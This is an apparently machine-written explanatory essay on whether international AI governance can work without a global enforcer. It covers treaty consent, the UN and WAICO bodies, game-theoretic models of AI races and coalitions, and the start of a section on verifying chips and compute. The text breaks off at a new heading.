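# Can international AI governance work without a global authority to enforce it?

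## Why no authority can impose AI rules on states

International AI governance is the effort by states to manage artificial intelligence through shared rules and institutions. Companies in a few countries build the most capable AI systems, but accidents or misuse could cause harm anywhere. A government can pass laws and make companies in its own country follow them, but there is no government above states. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, a term that does not imply disorder here. A global authority in the full sense could make rules that bind all states, judge breaches and compel even the strongest states to comply. No such body exists for AI or any other issue.

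International rules therefore usually work in two steps. A government makes a promise to other governments and then makes the companies on its territory act accordingly. Either step can fail, and most of the law on the subject concerns the promise.

### Consent, withdrawal and the veto

Sovereignty means that a state has final authority over what happens in its territory and answers to no higher government. The United Nations Charter of 1945 rests on the "sovereign equality" of its members. In law, Tuvalu and the United States have the same standing, and neither can legislate for the other.

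A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, a rule set out in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the standard statement of treaty law. If 190 of the UN's 193 members banned some kind of AI development by treaty, the other three could lawfully continue it. Customary law is a partial exception. A general practice that states accept as law binds even states that signed nothing, though a state that objected persistently while the practice was forming can be exempt. Frontier AI is too new to have much customary law of its own. Courts also depend on consent. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, can decide a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction.

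States can also withdraw their consent. Many treaties contain an exit clause, and even the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The US has withdrawn from climate accords and from the World Health Organization, and Chatham House, a London policy institute, counts these withdrawals among the causes of weaker international institutions. A state that leaves by the proper procedure has broken no rule, so the other members have no violation to punish.

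The UN Security Council comes closest to an exception. Its fifteen members can make decisions that bind every UN member state. In 2004, the Council passed Resolution 1540, which ordered all states to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state groups, without asking for the consent of states outside the Council. It could in principle do something similar for dangerous AI. But it would need nine votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States, the five permanent members. The Council could therefore impose AI rules on the other 188 UN members against their will, but not on these five, which include the United States and China, home to the overwhelming majority of leading AI companies.

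The Nicaragua case shows how a state can use both exit and the veto to resist a court ruling. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States had already withdrawn from the proceedings and ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. The UN Charter leaves enforcement of the court's judgments to the Security Council, where the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance.

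### Ten states and one safety measure

A small example with illustrative numbers shows the usual reason states would want a common rule, even though each can regulate its own companies. Suppose ten states of equal size each have a laboratory that plans one training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model. A run brings its home state a gain worth 30, but it also risks an accident. The expected damage (the damage multiplied by its probability) is 100, spread evenly so that each state bears 10. A safety measure costs 20 and cuts the total expected damage to 5.

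The measure benefits the ten states as a group because it costs 20 and prevents 95 in damage. But the state that pays for it loses overall, since it spends 20 to cut its own share of the damage from 10 to 0.5, a saving of only 9.5. The table shows the result for one state after all ten runs.

| | The other nine take the measure | The other nine skip it |
|---|---|---|
| This state takes the measure | 5 | −80.5 |
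| This state skips it | 15.5 | −70 |

Skipping the measure leaves a state 10.5 better off whatever the others do. All ten therefore skip it, and each ends at −70, although each would have ended at 5 if all had used it. In this example, requiring the measure on every run is the optimal scheme, meaning the set of AI rules that would best serve all states together if every state joined and obeyed. The scheme doesn't ban the runs, because they are worth having once they are safe enough. The state in the bottom left corner, which gets 15.5 because the other nine are careful, is free riding, which means that it benefits from their restraint without contributing.

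More generally, with *n* equal states, a measure that costs *c* and prevents damage *d* benefits the world whenever *d* is larger than *c*, but a state acting alone gains only if *d/n* is larger than *c*. States therefore don't take measures that cost between *d/n* and *d*, or between 9.5 and 95 in the example.

Real states differ in size. A state that bore 40 per cent of the damage would save 38 by taking the measure, so it would pay the 20 without any treaty. The break-even share is about 21 per cent. The United States and China could lose a great deal in a global accident, so some precautions may be in their interest even if nobody else takes them. Rivalry makes acting alone less attractive. Chatham House describes a race for a strategic advantage that the loser could not match. If falling behind a rival adds another 20 to the cost of the measure, the break-even share doubles to about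 42 per cent. That extra cost largely disappears when the rivals slow down together, which is probably the best reason for two large states to want a common rule even when each would act alone if the measure cost less.

The example also assumes that governments agree on the numbers, but they differ widely on how much AI matters and how dangerous it is. Chatham House argues that agreements cannot proceed without some shared assessment of the risk. A state that expects damage of 15 where others expect 100 will see the 20-point measure as a waste, even for the world as a whole.

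### The work a regulator does

If the ten laboratories stood in one country, its government would have a familiar way out. A domestic regulator, together with the legislature and courts behind it, does five things:

- It sets the rule, which then applies to every company, including those that argued against it.
- It monitors. Inspectors can enter a site, and the law obliges companies to hand over records.
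- It judges whether a company has broken the rule, and the company cannot refuse to appear.
- It punishes, through fines, closures or prosecutions, so that breaking the rule costs more than keeping it.
- It compensates losers. A government can tax those who gain from a rule and pay those it hurts, which makes the rule easier to accept.

No single body does all of this between states. The European Union goes furthest, with a commission and a court whose decisions bind 27 countries, but each country joined by treaty and can leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020.

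National authorities also have trouble regulating AI, so international arrangements should not be measured against a perfect regulator. According to Chatham House, national authorities largely lack the computing resources to test the most advanced models themselves, and rely on what developers report or agree to show them. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while industry estimates put the 2026 capital spending of the largest cloud companies at $527 billion. The comparison is loose, because companies spend that money on data centres rather than on evading regulators, but it indicates how limited public-sector expertise is. Even a global authority with full legal powers would start with the same shortage of computing resources and expertise.

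The biggest difference between a state under a treaty and a company under a regulator is that the state had to agree to be bound. For states, participation, compliance and enforcement need to be considered separately. Participation is whether a state joins an agreement, and compliance is whether it then does what it promised. Enforcement is whatever leaves the state worse off for a breach or makes a breach impossible.

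Canada joined the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and promised to bring its emissions 6 per cent below the 1990 level. Its emissions instead ran well above that level. Under the protocol's penalty, a country that missed its target had to make up the excess in the following period, plus another 30 per cent. In December 2011 Canada announced that it was leaving the protocol, so the penalty could no longer be applied to it.

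Tougher penalties can therefore reduce participation, since a state that fears them can stay out or leave. If a treaty requires only what members would have done anyway, many will join and nearly all will comply, but very little will change. The number of signatories is hard to interpret without knowing their obligations.

### The institutions of December 2026

The UN has two bodies devoted to AI governance, and neither has enforcement powers. The General Assembly created both, but its resolutions on such matters are only recommendations. It cannot give these bodies a power to command states that it does not have itself.

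The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Assembly approved it by a large majority in February 2026 over strong objections from the United States, according to LexisNexis's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a recurring meeting that the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page describes as a platform for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share best practices. The first session took place in Geneva in July 2026. The panel presented a report there that it had completed in three months, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global governance mechanism, according to *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) by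 Xinhua, China's state news agency.

The panel could help with the disagreement about numbers, since states that trust the same estimate of a risk will more easily agree on a rule. It is doubtful that the UN track can go much further. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, holds that these initiatives cannot produce binding law on AI, and he sees no discussion at the UN of a treaty to regulate it. Chatham House adds that the UN's habit of deciding by consensus tends to weaken a text until nobody objects.

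China has promoted an organisation of its own design, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), calls it an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the founders include a dozen states in Asia, ten in Africa, and Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia. Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

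By 9 November, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization had 38 founding members, according to the Chinese foreign ministry (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, Xinhua, 2026). That is about a fifth of the UN's membership. A state that signs the agreement is normally bound only once it ratifies, usually after a vote at home. China was the first to ratify, by a vote of its legislature on 6 November (*China passes law against cross-border corruption*, Xinhua, 2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

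According to Magliveras's article-by-article review, the WAICO agreement empowers the organisation, once it is running, to match countries that need AI technology with countries that supply it, help members build their own capacity, encourage open-source development, and align national strategies, governance rules and technical standards. WAICO's remit covers only civilian AI. It has two organs, a Council of the member states and a Secretariat. Magliveras describes no inspectorate, no court and no penalties for a member that ignores a common standard. Members do owe annual contributions to the budget, and a member that withdraws, on at least a year's notice, must still settle what it owes.

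The voting rules leave some room for WAICO's powers to grow. The Council seeks consensus first, but if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting, provided two-thirds of all members attend. If all 38 founders ratify, a quorum would be 26 members, and if all 26 voted, 18 votes would carry a decision. The Council can also set up subsidiary bodies. Magliveras thinks WAICO could in time produce binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty, in which case a member might face a rule it had voted against.

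This is possible, but little in the launch suggests it. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026), another Xinhua report, describes WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation that will place no "unnecessary" constraints on its members' AI development. The first of its three priorities is to build capacity in developing countries. That fits Chatham House's observation that many governments in the Global South care more about access to infrastructure, data and computing power than about regulation. WAICO has attracted participation by offering access and asking for little. So far it has no rule on dangerous AI, and a future one would not bind the United States.

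The United States has consistently rejected global governance of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In June 2026 Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, said "We must dispel the myth of AI global governance" and named both the UN and WAICO. He was speaking at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on technology supply chains. At the same summit Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic growth, presented a declaration urging governments not to approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Landau said that more than 20 countries supported the initiative.

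China voices support for global governance, but it would probably resist a strong authority too. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) and training processes, while the United States sees no reason to constrain its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home. The institute concludes that lasting governance may come only after a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly worse than coordinating.

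That may be right about a strong central institution, but it is less clear that it holds for every kind of agreement. Landau criticised governance through international organisations, but the same administration builds partnerships with allies and held talks on AI with China in 2026. According to Chatham House, Beijing's difficulty is with one intrusive method of checking. Other methods may reveal less. Proposals for a world AI agency would give most of the regulator's work to a single institution, but states can also divide that work among themselves or do parts of it through trade and technology. Which of the regulator's five tasks can states carry out in these ways, and how well?

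## When states keep an agreement nobody can force on them

Governments keep many promises that no higher authority can enforce, usually because breaking them would leave them worse off. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of spy satellites. Each state can leave the other's satellites alone because it expects to lose its own if it attacks. Such an agreement is self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it given how the others will respond to a breach.

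Much of the theory goes back to a 1985 issue of the journal *World Politics*. In that issue, *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) notes that states cannot guarantee their promises under anarchy. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argue in the same issue that states can still cooperate, depending on how far their interests overlap, how much they care about the future and how many of them there are.

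### Four games

Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. Game theorists sort such situations by how each state ranks the four possible outcomes. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one state, and the other state's payoffs mirror them.

| Game | Both restrain | Only the rival restrains | Both race | Only this state restrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
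| Stag hunt | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Chicken | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Deadlock | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The prisoner's dilemma is the ten-state example with two players. Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does (5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, 1 instead of 0 if the rival races). So both race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they held back. A promise alone doesn't change this, because each state gains by breaking it.

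*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models choose in strategic situations, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) does the same, using a formula in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the strength of the rivalry. A state that pauses alone loses security, but the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if it also leaves both states worse off than mutual restraint would. Two states with equal capability *m* each have security of (1 − ψ)*m*, which grows as both race if ψ is below 1. The race therefore leaves both worse off only if ψ is above 1, or if the shared risk of losing control of AI also counts.

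The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare each alone. A state in this game wants to show restraint if its rival does, and races only because it fears the rival will race. With the payoffs in the table, restraint has the higher expected payoff if the state thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to show restraint. If the payoff for showing restraint alone is −10 instead of 0, that threshold rises to about 85 per cent. *GT-HarmBench* classifies the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and reassurance would do more good there than penalties.

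In a game of chicken, the worst outcome for both states is that both race, for instance because the race would very probably end in a disaster that destroys them both. Each would rather give way than race to the end, but wants the other to give way first. Both may therefore try to look committed to racing, and neither may back down in time.

In deadlock, both states prefer racing each other to mutual restraint, so better inspections or heavier penalties for breaking a treaty would make no difference.

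### Whether the major powers want an agreement

Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues that AI safety advocates wrongly treat international governance as a coordination problem that a clever design could solve to everyone's satisfaction. In Leicht's view, no major AI power has a meaningful incentive to advance a solution the others could accept. The United States builds most frontier models and controls much of the chip supply. Leicht notes, as Chatham House does, that the country could regulate its companies at home. It also has no regulatory standard of its own to export, and it mostly wants other things from other countries, such as manufacturing, military bases and intelligence. Smaller powers have little leverage, and the leading states may see their initiatives as attempts to catch up.

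The other part of the argument is that governments keep revising their view of what AI is and how much it matters, and each revision can undo earlier compromises. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law on products. When AI became politically important, heads of government took over from ministry advisers and reopened what the advisers had settled, and the act almost failed. A global treaty would take years to negotiate, and governments' views would change several times in that period.

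Leicht expects narrow deals instead, made in a hurry after something has gone wrong. One precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The naval race continued for four years after the First World War and stopped only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is another precedent. It dealt with one danger from one country and won the support of both China and Russia, though it did not last.

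These precedents also show that a deadlock can end. Britain and the United States signed once the race cost more than it was worth to them. By then, their payoffs had moved out of the bottom row of the table. Leicht accepts that a deadlock can end and disputes only that it will end before the harm occurs.

Events in 2026 fit the deadlock view only in part. On 8 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of an AI pause, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress, 2026). A government in deadlock would keep racing even if China stopped. Bessent's reason was that China would not stop, which fits a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. It is also a convenient reason for a government that would not pause in any case. At the White House later that month, President Xi urged AI safeguards while President Trump resisted curbs, according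 to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

Even so, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That promise may require little change from either side, since both militaries have their own reasons to keep officers in charge. It is some evidence that the two governments want narrow agreements, but very little that they would accept a limit on development.

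*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary for AI Frontiers, agrees with Leicht that politics is the main obstacle, but treats it as one governments could remove. It argues that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies without waiting for new technology. The rest of the theory matters only if governments can at some point prefer mutual restraint to a race.

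### Punishment in later rounds

A prisoner's dilemma changes if the same two states play it again and again, because each can punish the other later for what it does now. The standard analysis uses four symbols:

- *T*, the temptation, is what a state gets in a round when it races and its rival restrains.
- *R*, the reward, is what each gets when both restrain.
- *P*, the punishment, is what each gets when both race.
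- δ, the discount factor, is the weight a state puts on the next round relative to this one. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is lower if the state is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round.

Suppose both states follow a harsh rule. They restrain until someone races, and after that they race forever. A state that complies gets *R* in every round, which is worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats gets *T* once and *P* from then on, worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good as cheating if

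δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the threshold discount factor is 2/4, or 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, complying is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14. At 0.3, complying is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4, so the agreement collapses.

The calculation assumes that the rival notices a breach at once and reacts in the next round. If the breach goes unpunished for three rounds, the cheater collects 5 three times before the payoff drops to 1. The condition becomes δ³ ≥ 0.5, which raises the threshold for δ to about 0.79. With six unpunished rounds, the threshold would be about 0.89. Slow detection therefore makes the agreement harder to sustain, just as impatience does, and so does a government's indecision after it has seen the breach.

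Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. If each state expects the other to race in every round, racing forever is also stable, and they need a different shared expectation to stop. The rule of permanent punishment also leaves no way back to cooperation after a violation. States could use milder rules such as tit-for-tat, in which each state copies its rival's last move, but a mistake can then set off a long run of retaliation.

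### A lead that ends the game

Repeated play protects an agreement only as long as there is a later round in which to punish cheating. If cheating for long enough gives a state a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that other states can no longer punish it, the threat of future punishment stops working when the victims need it.

The example above can include this possibility. Suppose a state that cheats has a chance *w* of gaining a decisive advantage by the next round. If it gains the advantage, it gets 5 in every later round. If it doesn't, the usual punishment follows. At a discount factor of 0.9, cheating is now worth 14 + 36*w*, compared with 30 for complying, so the state cheats if it thinks *w* is above 44 per cent. If the advantage is worth 20 a round, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent.

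Patience hardly helps. Those two limits rise only to 50 per cent and about 11 per cent as the discount factor approaches 1, because a patient state values a permanent prize as much as it fears a permanent punishment. A state that fears its rival will think this way also has reason to move first.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes from a similar model of two rival blocs that the most stable agreement is the one that adds least to the first defector's chance of winning the race. By that standard, states should consider how much computing power and know-how a violator could turn to racing on the day it left the agreement, and how fast the others could follow.

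When a single breach could settle the contest, it makes more sense to treat the decision as one gamble. Let *p* be the chance that others catch the violation before it pays off, *G* the gain if they do not, and *S* the loss if they do. (The lower-case *p* has nothing to do with the payoff *P*.) The violator loses *S* with probability *p* and gains *G* with probability 1 − *p*, so the threat deters it if

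*pS* > (1 − *p*)*G*, or equivalently *p* > *G*/(*G* + *S*).

The table shows how high *p* has to be.

| | Loss if caught (*S*) = 5 | Loss if caught (*S*) = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain (*G*) = 10 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Gain (*G*) = 100 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Gain (*G*) = 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.95 |

The share of violations that others must catch to deter cheating depends only on the ratio of gain to loss. A penalty of 5 deters a violation worth 10 if others catch two in three, but to deter a violation worth 100 they must catch more than 95 in 100. If a violation could bring world dominance, no monitoring system is likely to be good enough unless the penalty is also enormous. Finding the evidence after the violator has won does not increase *p*.

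Governments have to guess at these numbers, a fact the formula leaves out. Whether a state is deterred from violating the agreement depends on its own estimate of *p*, so even a good monitoring system won't deter a state that doesn't believe it works. Other states also won't join unless they have confidence in the system. An older race model, in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), includes a simple version of *p*. In each round, there is some probability that the public finds out which developers ignored safety, and those developers then earn nothing.

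Each mechanism that might replace a global authority changes one or more of these quantities. Inspections and intelligence raise *p*. Sanctions and the loss of trade or chips raise *S*. Limits built into chips can lower *G*, because a violator that cannot use its hardware freely gains less by cheating. Sharing the benefits of AI also lowers *G*, because states then gain less by coming first.

### Models of an AI race

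The payoffs in these examples are invented. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have built models in which the payoffs follow from assumptions about speed, safety and risk.

The best known is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and extends. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

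If all teams know each other's capabilities, the runner-up will cut its safety to overtake the leader whenever it prefers a risky win to a safe loss. The leader can prevent this only by keeping its safety level at or below its lead divided by the enmity between teams (*e*). With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, which cuts the chance of disaster to 40 per cent. Close races between bitter rivals are therefore the most dangerous. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

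Later models relax the assumption that everyone moves once. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe (2022) model a race over time to deploy a risky technology, in which contestants can learn more by waiting to act. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) study how much contestants invest in safety when their capabilities differ and they have incomplete information about those capabilities.

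In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study the role of information in a continuing race. In their model, two firms choose their development speed at every moment, from a full pause to maximum speed, while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of the safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. The economists think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

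Suppose the two firms' profits grow by 20 per cent a year when both advance at full speed, and safety research moves at half that speed. Slowing down to match it would cost each firm 10 percentage points of growth a year. If the risk is constant, both are better off slowing down together once racing brings a yearly disaster rate above about 10 per cent. But each firm is also tempted by the extra profit from pulling ahead alone.

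Fudenberg and Koh find three ranges of risk. At low risk, the firms race. At high risk, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. In between, both patterns are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research and more patience favour restraint, but even very fast safety research does not rule out racing.

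They also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and his colleagues, by contrast, had found that information was harmful. The results probably differ because a team in a single-move race that learns its rival is close can only cut its own safety, while a team in a continuing race can also threaten to speed up if its rival does. To make that threat, it has to be able to see what the rival is doing.

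A game that researchers have used in laboratory experiments produces the same three ranges. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the rules. In each round, two companies each choose a safe or an unsafe step, and the unsafe step carries them 1.5 times as far. The race lasts nine rounds on average. A random draw at the end can wipe out everything a company has earned, and the chance of this grows with the number of unsafe steps the company took, up to a maximum that the experimenters set.

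*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates the expected payoffs when each company plays either safe or unsafe throughout. If both are safe, each expects 59. A company that is unsafe against a safe rival expects 121.6 if it survives the draw, and the rival gets 5.4. If both are unsafe, each expects 68 if it survives. When the maximum risk is below 51.5 per cent, the only stable outcome is both companies being unsafe. When it is above 92.1 per cent, the only stable outcome is both being safe. Between those figures, both outcomes are stable.

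Companies in this game become careful only at these very high levels of risk. A reckless company in the game also endangers only itself. If an AI accident would hurt everyone, a careful state would share the damage from its rival's recklessness, so it would gain less from being careful. The human players tended to take more unsafe steps when they fell behind, so a state that is losing may be harder to hold to an agreement.

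Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. Two states choose to race, with an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or to pause. Their choice depends on the gap between them, the advantage to the winner, the cost of losing control, and how sure they are that superintelligence is possible at all. Four outcomes emerge:

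- If the cost of losing control is high enough, both states pause without needing any promise from the other.
- At a somewhat lower cost they are in a stag hunt, and each pauses only if it trusts the other to do so.
- If the cost is low compared with the fear of losing, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

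A smaller advantage to the winner makes a joint pause easier, and so does moderate doubt about whether anyone can win. Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but argue that it is growing because experts and the public increasingly fear a loss of control. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The mathematics doesn't depend on their affiliation, but the claim that fear is growing rests on statements and polls, and the officials who decide may see the risk differently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed worse.

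*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into three parts: impatience, danger that falls partly on others, and the prize for beating a rival. A treaty between rivals can make each side take the harm to the other into account and can reduce the prize for winning, but it can't remove a government's impatience.

No experiment can show how two nuclear powers would behave, and the exact thresholds mean little outside the models. The pattern of three ranges is more convincing because models with different assumptions produce it. In the middle range, an agreement could hold with little enforcement, as long as each side can see what the other is doing. But rivals may disagree about which range they are in.

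### When many states have to join

Most of these models have two players, but an agreement on AI may need more. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines how many states would join an agreement that no third party can enforce. The following example uses a simple version of its approach with invented numbers.

Ten identical states can each restrain their AI development. A state that does so gives each of the ten, itself included, a benefit of 1, and loses 3.5. No state restrains alone, because it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. If all ten restrain, each gains 10 − 3.5 = 6.5, for a total of 65.

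States first decide whether to join a coalition, and the coalition then does whatever is best for its members as a group. With *k* members, one member's restraint brings the group a benefit of *k* and a loss of 3.5. The coalition therefore chooses restraint only if it has at least four members.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
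| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

A coalition of four is stable. If a member leaves, the other three stop restraining, and the leaver's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0. If an outsider joins, its payoff falls from 4 to 1.5. Larger coalitions shrink because members gain by leaving. In a coalition of all ten, for example, each member gets 6.5, but one that leaves gets 9 because the other nine keep restraining. Only four states therefore join, and the ten states' combined payoff is 26, instead of the 65 they would get if all joined.

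Changing the cost shows that large coalitions form when there is little to gain from them. At a cost of 9.5, a coalition will act only if all ten states are members. All ten join, because the coalition would end if any of them left, but full cooperation is worth a total of only 5. At a cost of 1.5, full cooperation would be worth 85, but only two states join and the total is 17. The ten-state safety measure, which cost 20 and saved each state 9.5, would attract three members.

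Barrett also studied a repeated version in which states must be willing to punish an offender when the time comes, rather than forgive it and start again. In both versions, agreements achieve little when many states share the problem. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, describe small coalitions as the consensus in this literature, but note that this consensus rests on examples with particular cost and benefit functions, so it is not a general law.

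The result is less discouraging for frontier AI than for climate change, as long as very few states can build the most advanced systems. A coalition of two could then cover most of the danger. If the necessary chips and methods become cheaper, more states will be able to build these systems, and an agreement that works for two states today may face Barrett's problem later. The example also assumes that members cannot treat outsiders worse than they treat each other. If they can deny outsiders something valuable, such as trade or chips, staying out becomes less attractive.

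### Bargaining over the terms

All of this assumes that the terms of the agreement are already settled. Fearon argues that states must first agree on which of many possible deals to enforce, and that different deals favor different states. For example, a freeze on AI development at current levels would preserve the leader's advantage, while a higher common ceiling would let the others catch up.

An unequal deal is harder to enforce. In the repeated game above, both states got 3 from mutual restraint, and each needed a discount factor of at least 0.5. If one state gets 4 and the other gets 2, the one getting 2 needs a discount factor of at least 0.75. Fearon's condition has the same form and includes the delay before a rival can detect a breach and respond.

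A state that cares about the future is easier to hold to an agreement, but it also has more reason to wait for better terms, because it will live with them for a long time. Fearon models the negotiation as a contest in which each side holds out until the other concedes. Suppose that the two possible deals split a yearly benefit of 1 either 60–40 or 40–60, and that each state loses 0.1 a year while there is no deal. If the states do not settle at once, the average wait is two years when they discount the future at 10 per cent a year, and ten years when they discount it at 2 per cent.

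Ten years would be far too long to wait for a deal on AI. The wait is shorter if going without a deal hurts more. If each side loses 0.5 a year without one, the wait falls from ten years to about five and a half. This is consistent with Leicht's expectation that governments will settle only once the damage is plain.

Shifts in power make bargaining harder still. A state that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. Tingley finds that war is then more likely when the states are more likely to keep interacting, because the declining state has more to lose by waiting. Rapid AI progress could put either the United States or China in the declining state's position, or lead both to believe they are in it.

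Fearon's model also bears on the claim that the major powers do not want a deal. If states expect that nobody could enforce an agreement, they have no reason to negotiate seriously, and an observer might mistake their indifference for deadlock. Some of Leicht's own evidence can be read this way, since Leicht also lists the political drawbacks of intrusive inspections among the obstacles. Cheaper and less intrusive checks might therefore affect whether governments negotiate, as well as whether they comply with what they sign. Such checks would not sway a government that preferred to race even if it were certain its rival had stopped.

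## How states can check each other's compliance

When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know and asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on monitoring computing clusters, quotes the remark. A government that would pause if its rival did needs a way to check whether the rival has paused.

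Verification is how one state finds out whether another is complying. It raises *p*, the chance that others catch a violation before the violator benefits from it. It also lets a state that keeps its promises show this to a rival that expects it to cheat.

### What there is to inspect

An agreement on AI could set rules for five things, which differ in how much an outsider can see:

- Chips are physical objects, and only a few companies make the specialised processors that train and run advanced AI.
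- Data centres, the buildings that house the chips, are visible from above if they are large.
- A training run lasts weeks or months inside those buildings and leaves little outside trace except its electricity use.
- A deployed model runs on chips to answer requests, and anyone who holds its weights can copy it.
- Research consists of ideas, code and experiments, many of them small.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are the easiest AI input to control. Monitoring everyone who knows how to build AI is probably infeasible, and it is very hard for a state to prove that it has kept no copy of a dataset. Some proposals would still require states to monitor people. For example, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous research as well as the scale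 of training.

Missiles and warships are easier to check than AI chips. In the naval agreements of the early twentieth century, governments did without inspections because nobody could hide a fleet under construction. But the same AI chips can be used to train a prohibited model, answer customers' questions or simulate the weather. An inspector beside a running computer would learn almost nothing without special tools. According to Harack and colleagues, detailed data on how the hardware is running often don't reveal the type of work, even when nobody is hiding anything.

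A state can prove that it has an AI system by switching it on, but it has no comparable way to prove that no team on its territory is building one. Tracking computing power partly solves this problem because the supply is limited. The more of a state's chips inspectors can account for, the less computing power is left for forbidden projects.

### From the chip factory to the training run

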